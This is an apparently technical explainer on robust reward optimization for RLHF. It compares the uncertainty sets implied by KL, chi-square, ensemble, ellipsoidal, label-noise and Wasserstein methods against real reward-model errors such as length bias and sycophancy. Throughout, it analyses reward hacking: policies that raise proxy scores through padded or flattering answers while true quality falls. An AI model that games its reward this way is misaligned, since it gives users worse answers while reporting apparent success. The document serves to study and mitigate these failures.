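# Do the error models assumed by robust reward optimization match how reward models fail?

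## Reward models, their errors and the idea of an uncertainty set

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers of chat assistants train it on human or AI judgements and then train the assistant to score well on it, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They use a reward model because the judges could never grade every response themselves. Its estimates are sometimes wrong, and an assistant trained too heavily to raise its score increasingly gives responses that score well without being good.

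Robust reward optimization is a family of methods for limiting this damage. A robust method uses a set of reward functions, any of which might be the true one, and looks for the behaviour whose worst-case reward across the set is highest. The choice of set is an assumption about what the errors look like. Many sets treat all directions of error alike, or allow more error where training data were scarce. Real errors have more pattern than that. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists inflated length and sycophancy (undue agreement with the user) among the documented forms.

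### Fitting a reward model and optimizing against it

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the training data usually consist of pairs. For a prompt $x$, an annotator sees two responses and marks the better. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links these choices to a hidden quality $r$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

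Two responses of equal quality each have a 50% chance of being chosen. With a quality gap of 1, the better response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3 it has a 95% chance. Developers fit the network by adjusting it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula. In practice, they build the network by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with a new one that returns a single score (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

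That score is the proxy reward, $\hat r$. The true reward, $r^*$, is the quality the proxy is meant to measure. Optimization starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the language model before optimization. The simplest kind, best-of-n selection, leaves the model unchanged. It draws $n$ responses from the model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger $n$ means more optimization pressure.

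Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The usual objective rewards a policy $\pi$ for its average score and charges it for straying from the reference:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a training method:

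$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For a single prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{opt}})$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{opt}}$. The optimum is therefore the reference policy reweighted by score, with each extra $\beta$ points multiplying a response's relative probability by $e$, about 2.7. Actual training only approximates this optimum.

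A reward model may err by adding the same amount $f(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt $x$. This amount cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, so it cannot be detected from comparisons within a prompt. It also cancels against $Z(x)$ in the optimum, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, and it does not affect best-of-n, which only compares candidates for the same prompt. Two reward models that differ only by such shifts therefore lead to identical behaviour, even if the shifts are a thousand points, so any sensible measure of error has to remove them first.

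### Why optimization finds the errors

Reward error is the proxy reward minus the true reward, $e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$. Putting $\hat r = r^* + e$ into the optimum gives

$$\pi_{\text{opt}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, \exp(r^*/\beta)\, \exp(e/\beta)$$

A response that the reward model overrates by two points gains as much probability as one that really is two points better. Lowering $\beta$ strengthens both effects.

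Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to compute by hand. There are five possible outputs:

| Output | Probability under the reference | True reward | Proxy reward | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | +0.52 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | +0.90 |

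On ordinary samples this proxy looks excellent. Its average error under the reference policy is less than 0.01 in size, because the two badly overrated outputs turn up only once in 25 draws. Best-of-n selection changes how often they turn up:

| n | Chance of returning d or e | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 28% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 93% | 0.93 | 0.35 |
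| 512 | nearly 100% | 0.99 | 0.12 |

The true reward more than doubles by $n = 8$ and then falls well below its starting point, while the proxy reward climbs throughout. Wahi also tries a second proxy whose large error is on the common output a, and selecting with it lowers the true reward from the start. The damage depends on where the errors lie relative to what optimization favours, and the average error gives little information about that.

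This rise and fall is known as reward overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large reward model as the true reward, which they could then track exactly, and training smaller proxies on its labels. Under best-of-n, the true reward followed $d(a - b\,d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and then declines. Overoptimization also occurs with public reward models on tasks whose answers can be checked. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a public reward model to select among answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $n = 512$. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

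Random noise explains part of this. When you pick the candidate with the best measurement, that measurement is, on average, too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a case in which a change does harm of size $h$, the measurement has normal noise with standard deviation $h$, and developers accept the change only if it appears to help. The measurement is unbiased before selection, but among accepted changes it overstates the benefit by about $1.53h$ on average.

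But independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is the sum of a normally distributed true reward and such noise, the expected true reward rises by $\mathrm{Var}(r^*)/(\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Var}(e))$ for each unit increase in the proxy. They observed a decline, so either the noise had a different distribution or the errors depended on the responses in some other way. A model of the wrong form can be enough to cause large errors in the predicted outcome of the chosen option. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where a straight-line model, fitted to randomized data, has an arbitrarily small mean squared error and still badly overstates the outcome of the option it ranks first.

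More data does help, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in a simplified model that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, closely fit the predicted dependence on $M$. In both the theory and the experiments, the labels come from the true reward, at worst with random noise added. The results therefore don't cover annotators who consistently prefer longer answers, because more labels from them would only make the estimate of that preference more precise.

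### The max-min problem

Robust optimization is older than language models. In the general form that Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, survey, a decision-maker who does not know some quantity exactly writes down a set of values it might take and chooses the decision that holds up best across the whole set. For rewards, the problem reads

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{r \in \mathcal{U}} \; \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\big)$$

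The set $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set. The inner minimum finds the reward function in it that is worst for a given policy, and the outer maximum picks the policy whose worst case is best. Subtracting the reference policy's reward makes the result a gain over the starting point and cancels the harmless shifts that depend only on the prompt.

An uncertainty set has a size, a shape and a centre, which is normally the proxy reward. If the size is zero, the set contains only the proxy, and the method reduces to ordinary optimization. Bertsimas and colleagues note that, as a rough rule, a larger set gives more protection but lowers the objective. The shape determines how that protection is spread over different kinds of error.

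Optimizing for the worst case often amounts to subtracting a penalty from the estimated reward. Hahami and colleagues show that in one version, where the belief about a response's reward is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the robust score is $\mu - s^2/2\beta$. Lowering the reward of a response where the reward model is uncertain is called pessimism, and it can only act on errors that show up in $s^2$.

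### Errors as directions

Shape is hard to picture for functions of arbitrary text, so theorists usually simplify. They describe each pair of prompt and response by a list of numbers, the features $\phi(x,y)$, and treat the reward as a weighted sum of them, $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$. This is close to how reward models work, since the final layer computes such a sum from the network's internal representation, which has 4,096 entries in a model like LLaMA 7B. The simplification is that the features stay fixed, whereas real training adjusts them too. The entries have no names, but for illustration they might be correctness, length and agreement with the user.

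A reward function is now a list of weights, and its error is the vector $\delta = \hat w - w^*$, the proxy weights minus the true ones. If optimization shifts the average features of the responses by $v$, the proxy overstates the gain in reward by $\delta \cdot v$. A large error in the weight on length therefore has no effect if optimization leaves the average length unchanged.

The simplest uncertainty set is a norm ball, which holds every reward function within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of the proxy. Using ordinary distance between weights, the worst-case gain of a policy is

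$$\hat w \cdot v - \varepsilon \lVert v \rVert$$

The penalty depends on how far the features move and ignores where they move to. An ellipsoidal set is a stretched ball, wide where data are scarce and narrow where they are plentiful. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, build one from a matrix $\Sigma$ that records how much the compared responses differed along each direction. The set is all $w$ with $(w-\hat w)^\top \Sigma\, (w - \hat w) \le \varepsilon^2$, and the worst-case gain becomes

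$$\hat w \cdot v - \varepsilon \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

The penalty is now larger for moving along a direction that the comparisons rarely tested. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in one problem with four possible actions, choosing the action with the highest fitted reward leaves an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 however many comparisons there are, while the worst-case method's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the true reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also builds a confidence region around the fitted weights and then optimizes for the worst case within it.

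Structured error depends predictably on features of the response. In the linear model, $\delta$ lies mostly along a few identifiable directions, such as the one for length. These need not be the directions where data are scarce. Response length varies in almost every comparison, so an ellipsoid built from the data will be narrow in that direction, even if annotators' preference for long answers has pushed the weight on length far from its true value.

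A set is isotropic if it treats all directions of error as equally possible, which depends on how distance is measured. For example, if length is counted in hundreds of words, a ball of radius 0.5 allows the weight on length to be off by 0.5 points per hundred words. If length is counted in single words, the same radius allows an error of 50 points per hundred words. *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2021) makes the general point that rescaling the errors by a matrix turns a spherical set into an ellipsoidal one. Conversely, a suitable change of features turns any ellipsoid into a ball, so describing a set as a ball is informative only if the distance is also specified.

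### Two questions of fit

If the uncertainty set contains the true reward, a policy's true gain is at least its worst-case gain, because the worst case is a minimum over the set. Otherwise there is no such guarantee, although the method may still help by keeping the policy near the reference. The theorem in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) explicitly assumes that the true reward is in its set, which consists of all rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour.

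An uncertainty set that is too large forbids harmless improvements. It contains nearly anything, so every change looks bad in the worst case, and the best robust policy is to stay at the reference. Yu and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method that constrains the whole distribution of selected responses, because it penalizes all unusual responses equally, including those that are unusual because they are better.

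A toy case shows how the answers can differ. Let the features be correctness and length, with true weights (1, 0) and proxy weights (1, 0.5), so the proxy's only error is that it rewards length. One policy raises average correctness by one unit, and another raises average length by one unit.

| Uncertainty set around the proxy | Contains the true reward? | Worst-case gain, more correct | Worst-case gain, longer |
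|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | No | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ball of radius 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ellipsoid reaching 0.6 along correctness, 0.1 along length | No | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Line segment reaching 0.5 along length only | Yes | 1.0 | 0 |
| *True gain* | | *1.0* | *0* |

The ball blocks the padding but also discounts a real improvement by half. Under the ellipsoid, which has the shape it would have if length varied a lot in the data and correctness only a little, the two policies score equally well. The segment gives the right result for both, but only because whoever chose it already knew that length was the problem and that the weight on correctness was sound.

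## Working out which errors a robust method assumes

Papers often present a robust method as a penalty and leave the uncertainty set unstated. A short calculation recovers it. Suppose the method maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - P(\pi)$, where the penalty $P$ depends on the policy. The penalty covers an error function $e$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \le P(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

The left side is the amount by which the error inflates the policy's average score. If the penalty covers the actual error, the true reward of any policy is at least its penalized score, because $r^* = \hat r - e$. The assumed set is the set of all errors the penalty covers. When $P$ is convex, the worst error in this set inflates the score by exactly $P(\pi)$, so maximizing the penalized score is the same as maximizing the worst-case true reward over the set.

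### The KL penalty as a first example

Ordinary RLHF is already a robust method of a kind, because its objective includes the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved for a broad class of penalties that the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is also optimal for a worst-case reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, explicitly derived the set of rewards over which the worst case is taken.

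For the KL penalty, a covered error must satisfy $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le 0$ for every policy. This has the form of the usual RLHF objective with $e$ in place of the reward, and its maximum is $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\exp(e/\beta)]$. The set is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(e(x,y)/\beta)\big] \le 1 \quad \text{for each prompt } x$$

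A response with probability $p$ under the reference policy can be overrated by at most $\beta\log(1/p)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 0.07 points for a response that the reference policy produces half the time and 1.4 points for a one-in-a-million response. Overrating some responses also requires underrating others, because otherwise the average would exceed 1.

For a given policy, the worst error in the set is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. At the optimal policy this equals $\hat r - \beta\log Z(x)$, so the worst-case true reward is the same for every response. The optimal policy is therefore a hedge against the possibility that all the differences in score are error.

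Subtracting a constant from all the scores for a prompt brings any bounded error into the set without affecting behaviour. The constant is $c = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\exp(e/\beta)]$, and the guaranteed true reward falls by the same amount. The KL penalty therefore excludes no pattern of bounded error, but its guarantee is weaker for some patterns, particularly rare, large overratings. In Wahi's example with five outputs, $c$ is 0.016 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.39 at $\beta = 0.1$. The second value exceeds the reference policy's average true reward of 0.31.

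Shifts can also make an uncertainty set look bigger than it is. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions, each with a reward anywhere between 0 and 1. The possible pairs of rewards form a square, but only the difference between the rewards affects the choice, so a line segment from −1 to 1 describes the uncertainty just as well. Tasks with many steps have more of these redundant directions. Removing them leaves the optimal robust value unchanged and helps in practice, because a noisy search for the worst reward otherwise moves among rewards that all rank policies the same way.

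### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models that differ in, for example, their random seeds. Their scores for one response form a small distribution $p$, and developers need a rule for turning it into one number. Three common rules are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one problem, in which an imaginary adversary replaces $p$ by a worse distribution $Q$ and pays for the change:

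$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

To solve it, let $Q^*$ be proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which is $p$ tilted towards low rewards. Writing out the KL divergences shows that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and its minimum is zero, at $Q = Q^*$. The effective reward is therefore

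$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = \mu - \frac{s^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots$$

where $\mu$, $s^2$ and $\kappa_3$ are the mean, variance and third central moment of the scores. A very large $\beta$ makes changes unaffordable for the adversary and leaves the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, changes become free and the result is the minimum. For a normal distribution the series stops after the variance term, which gives the third rule, with the multiple fixed at $1/2\beta$ where practitioners usually tune it.

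Suppose that eight of ten members score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2:

| Rule | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Exact formula | 1.06 | −0.46 | −1.60 |
| Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ | 1.07 | −0.08 | −3.92 |
| Minimum | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

At $\beta = 1$ the adversary raises the weight of the two dissenters from 20% to 93%. The variance rule gives −0.08 if the variance is computed by dividing by ten, and −0.22 if it is computed by dividing by nine, the usual sample correction. At $\beta = 0.25$ the rule gives a score far below the lowest that any member gave, which no weighting of the members could produce. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default, because small ensembles estimate the higher-order terms badly. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error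 of about 71%.

The same paper also derives the formula with the signs reversed, $+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, from a Bayesian argument. This version raises the score of uncertain responses, to 1.78 in the example at $\beta = 1$. Disagreement among the members therefore doesn't justify pessimism without the worst-case assumption.

In the exact formula, the adversary can only move weight between scores that some member gave, so the assumed set only includes true rewards between the lowest and highest scores. If all ten members give a response 2 points, every rule returns 2, however bad the response is. This assumption rules out common-mode error, the part of the error that all members share, but experiments with real ensembles have found such shared failures.

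The minimum rule can be applied to each response separately or to each member's average score. Suppose one member scores two responses at 2 and 0, another scores them at 0 and 2, and the policy gives each response half the time. Taking the minimum for each response gives an average of 0, while averaging first and then taking the lower member's average gives 1. Taking the minimum for each response assumes a larger set of reward functions, because it includes those that agree with one member on one response and with the other member on the next.

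Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, write their objective in the second way and then soften it. They combine a nominal reward $\hat r$ with the worst member of a finite set:

$$J_\lambda = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] + (1-\lambda)\min_i \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] = \min_i \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\lambda\hat r + (1-\lambda) r_i\big]$$

Both parts carry the same KL penalty, which is left out here. The right-hand side shows that the mixture is itself a worst case over a set in which each reward has moved a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the nominal reward. Raising $\lambda$ shrinks the set without changing its shape.

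The reward model has five heads on a shared LLaMA3-8B network. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the head with the smallest standard deviation on a response supplies the nominal reward. After 800 training steps, average benchmark accuracy was higher than under standard RLHF, by 2.42% with $\lambda = 0.4$ and by 2.03% with $\lambda = 0.6$. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they would not show whether the answers had become longer or more flattering. The heads also share nearly all their parameters, so a mistake in the shared network affects all five.

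Part of the benefit may come from weaker training. Yan and colleagues replaced every head's reward with random noise and trained for 200 steps. Nearly all benchmark scores fell, most with a single random reward, less with the minimum of the random rewards, and least with a constant reward, which gives the policy nothing to learn. The minimum of five independent standard normal draws has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a single draw, so it is closer to a constant.

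### Ellipsoids over the last layer

The ellipsoidal set of Zhu and colleagues comes from $\Sigma$, the matrix of feature differences in the comparisons. Its penalty for a feature shift $v$ is $\varepsilon\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$, which corresponds to covering the weight errors $\delta$ with $\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta \le \varepsilon^2$. The ellipsoid in the earlier toy case was six times as wide along correctness as along length, which happens when length differences have 36 times the variance of correctness differences.

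The formula for the radius also tells you where the errors are supposed to come from. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, Zhu and colleagues prove that the true weights lie in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the radius is

$$\varepsilon = C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\alpha)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}$$

Here $B$ bounds the size of the weights, $\gamma$ depends on the range of possible rewards, and $C$ is a constant. The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The method adds a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix to $\Sigma$ to keep the ellipsoid finite in directions the data do not cover, and the second term accounts for this addition. No term allows for annotators who systematically misjudge some feature.

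The penalty also depends on a reference vector, which the algorithm uses as the baseline for measuring features. A policy whose average features match this vector receives no penalty. If the vector is the reference policy's average features, the method penalizes departures from those averages. With a different vector, the method would treat other behaviour as safe.

Last-layer methods take little compute because one network supplies both the reward and its uncertainty. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) introduced one such method, AdvPO, which reduced overoptimization on a dialogue dataset and a summarization dataset without the compute an ensemble requires. Its uncertainty estimate uses only the last layer, and the paper suggests that intermediate layers might improve it. If two responses have the same last-layer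 features, every reward function in an ellipsoid over last-layer weights gives them equal rewards. So if the network doesn't represent the difference between a correct proof and a plausible wrong one in its last layer, no reward function in the set gives the correct proof a higher reward.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* takes its matrix from another source. It first trains the reward model to compress each response into features that predict the preference labels and retain little else. During reinforcement learning it then penalizes the Mahalanobis distance between a response's features $h$ and the responses of the initial model. This distance counts standard deviations, so a given shift costs less along a direction in which the initial responses already vary a lot. If those responses have mean $m$ and covariance $S$, then

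$$\varepsilon\sqrt{(h-m)^\top S^{-1}(h-m)} = \max_{\delta^\top S\,\delta\,\le\,\varepsilon^2} \delta\cdot(h-m)$$

The right-hand side is the largest overrating that a weight error in an ellipsoid can cause, so the penalty is a form of pessimism, as the paper states. The penalty applies to each response separately, so the worst weights can differ between responses, just as the lowest-scoring member of an ensemble can differ when the minimum is taken for each response.

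The evidence for this shape comes from experiments across four language models and 15 datasets, in which responses that exploited the reward model were far from the initial responses, while normal responses after training were not. A statistical test based on this finding flags a response if a normal distribution would produce a greater distance less than 1% of the time. The test detects strange responses well, but it is much weaker when a whole population of responses shifts modestly in a familiar direction. With a single feature, moving every response by one standard deviation raises the flagged share only from 1% to about 6%, so a policy could make all its answers noticeably longer and most of them would still pass.

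### Proxies with a known correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that the proxy and true reward have a correlation $\rho > 0$ on the reference policy's behaviour. They base this on how designers choose proxies. A traffic planner might use average speed as a proxy for short journeys because the two go together in ordinary traffic. But an optimized policy raised average speed by having automated cars block the on-ramps, which kept the cars behind them off the highway and let traffic there flow freely. Laidlaw and colleagues reject the assumption, made by some earlier robust methods, that the proxy is within a fixed distance of the true reward everywhere, because in many realistic cases the two differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

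The penalty follows in a few lines. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call them $\bar r$ (proxy) and $\bar r^*$ (true). A correlation of $\rho$ means that

$$\bar r = \rho\,\bar r^* + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;w$$

where $w$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. To find how much $w$ can inflate a policy's score, write $L = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the factor by which the policy changes each response's probability. Then

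$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[w] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(L-1)\,w] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(L-1)^2]} = \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The quantity under the last root is the chi-square divergence, another measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Rearranging gives a guarantee on the true gain:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar r^*] \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar r] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\Big)$$

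In the proxy's original units, the method therefore maximizes $\hat r$ minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. This penalty covers a norm ball of errors, namely all those whose standard deviation under the reference policy is at most $\lambda$.

The toy case shows the isotropy. Suppose correctness and length are uncorrelated under the reference policy, each with variance 1. The true reward is correctness alone, and the proxy is correctness plus half of length. Their correlation is 0.89, and $\lambda$ is exactly 0.5. If a policy shifts each feature in the way that adds the least divergence, one unit of correctness has a net reward of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and one unit of length has a net reward of $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, just as with the ball of radius 0.5 in the earlier comparison. Suppose there is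 also a third feature that neither reward depends on, such as the number of bullet points. One unit of it has a net reward of −0.5, because it receives the same penalty as length even though the proxy has no error in that feature.

Liu and colleagues calculate the exact worst case over all rewards with the given correlation. Any such reward has the form $\rho\,\bar r + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,u$, where $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. Apart from that, $u$ is completely free. It could be a preference for short answers, for long ones or for rhyme, and the correlation alone gives no reason to think one likelier than another. The proxy's own direction is already accounted for, so it drops out of the penalty:

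$$\min \mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar r^*] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar r] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar r]^2}$$

In the toy case, the exact calculation is slightly less cautious, giving the correct policy 0.6 per unit and the padded one 0. If a developer underestimates the correlation as 0.7, these figures drop to 0.31 and −0.33. The correlation also doesn't constrain the reward for responses that the reference policy never gives, so their worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low.

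The KL and chi-square penalties imply very different limits on how much a rare response can be overrated. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the chi-square set allows a one-in-a-million response to be overrated by 100 points, while the KL set with $\beta = 0.1$ allows 1.4. The KL penalty suits errors with thin tails, whereas the chi-square penalty requires only that the errors have finite variance. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of the policy. As a response becomes more likely under the policy than under the reference policy, the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the chi-square penalty grows with the ratio itself.

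Their RLHF experiment used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The initial policy had a true reward of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after optimization without a penalty. It rose to 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-square penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation across random seeds with the KL penalty, although the chi-square results varied less. Both scores are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not observe.

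In a simulation of insulin dosing, the choice of distribution on which to measure distance had a larger effect. Penalizing changes in the doses failed to improve on the initial policy under any divergence tested, because small changes in dosing accumulated into dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing changes in the combinations of states and doses that the policy produced raised the true reward from −72,600 to −47,600. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but for an agent that acts over many steps, the choice of distribution helps define the assumed error set.

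### Errors in the preference data

Some methods place the uncertainty one step earlier, in the labels. The simplest assumption is that annotators reverse their choice at random with some probability $\eta$ below one half. If the true probability of preferring the first response is $q$, the data show

$$\tilde q = (1-2\eta)\,q + \eta$$

When labels are reversed at random with probability $\eta = 0.1$, a 95% preference appears as 86%. The reversals pull every preference towards 50% without changing which response wins more often, so a robust method can correct for them by solving for the original preference, $q$.

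This correction increases the error caused by consistent bias. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and annotators choose the longer one 73% of the time. Random reversals can't turn a 50% preference into 73%, so the model fits the whole difference as quality and overrates the longer answer by 1 point. Correcting for an assumed reversal rate of 10% raises the 73% to 79% and the error to 1.3 points.

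A KL ball around the dataset represents another kind of error, an unrepresentative mix of comparisons. The worst case over the ball reweights the comparisons, with weights that grow exponentially with the reward model's loss on them, by the same calculation as for ensembles. The adversary cannot add comparisons or change labels, because the KL divergence is infinite for anything absent from the data. If annotators favour the longer of two equally good answers in 80% of cases, a radius of 0.22 is enough to give the two sides equal weight. The same radius would also let the adversary increase the share of an arbitrary 1% of the comparisons to 13%. If all annotators agree on a wrong preference, no reweighting will remove it. The high-loss comparisons that gain weight include those in which a careful annotator was not swayed by padding, but also ordinary labelling mistakes, which a correction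 for random reversals would discount.

Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so a Wasserstein ball can contain values that never occurred in the data. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to the rewards themselves. They list all possible responses to a prompt as $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and start from certainty that the proxy is right. A KL ball around a certainty contains nothing else. A Wasserstein ball does, and they prove that, as far as average rewards matter, it amounts to

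$$\Big\{ r : \Big(\sum_i |r(y_i) - \hat r(y_i)|^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \delta \Big\}$$

For $p = 1$, $\delta$ bounds the total error over all responses. The worst case puts all of that error on the policy's most likely response, so the penalty is $\delta\max_i\pi(y_i)$. The penalty therefore depends on how concentrated the policy is, not on which response the proxy ranks highest.

If $p$ is infinite, every response can be wrong by up to $\delta$. The worst case then lowers all rewards by $\delta$, which is one of the harmless shifts, and the robust method behaves exactly like ordinary optimization. A penalty returns only if the method compares the policy with something. Wang and colleagues compare it with the best policy for the same rewards, and minimize the worst-case regret, which is the shortfall against that policy. For $p = 1$ it equals

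$$\delta + \max_i\big(\hat r(y_i) - \delta\,\pi(y_i)\big) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]$$

If three responses have proxy rewards 2, 1.5 and 0, and $\delta = 1$, ordinary optimization always gives the first. Optimizing the worst-case reward gives the first two with equal probability, while optimizing the worst-case regret gives the first 75% of the time and the second 25%. The two robust methods use the same proxy and the same set, so the regret method is less cautious only because of its objective.

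The shape of this set has little to do with how reward models fail. Wang and colleagues chose $p = 1$ because the correction for a sampled response then depends only on that response's own probability and is easy to compute. They show that an infinite $p$ would give the same correction with twice the budget, and that no value in between has this property. The set also treats responses as unrelated items, so two answers that differ by a comma can have entirely separate errors. A length bias shifts the rewards of a vast number of responses at once, so it uses up an enormous budget. The default budget in their experiments averages 2.5 points per possible response. A ball of that size contains a typical length bias, but it also contains almost any other pattern of moderate errors.

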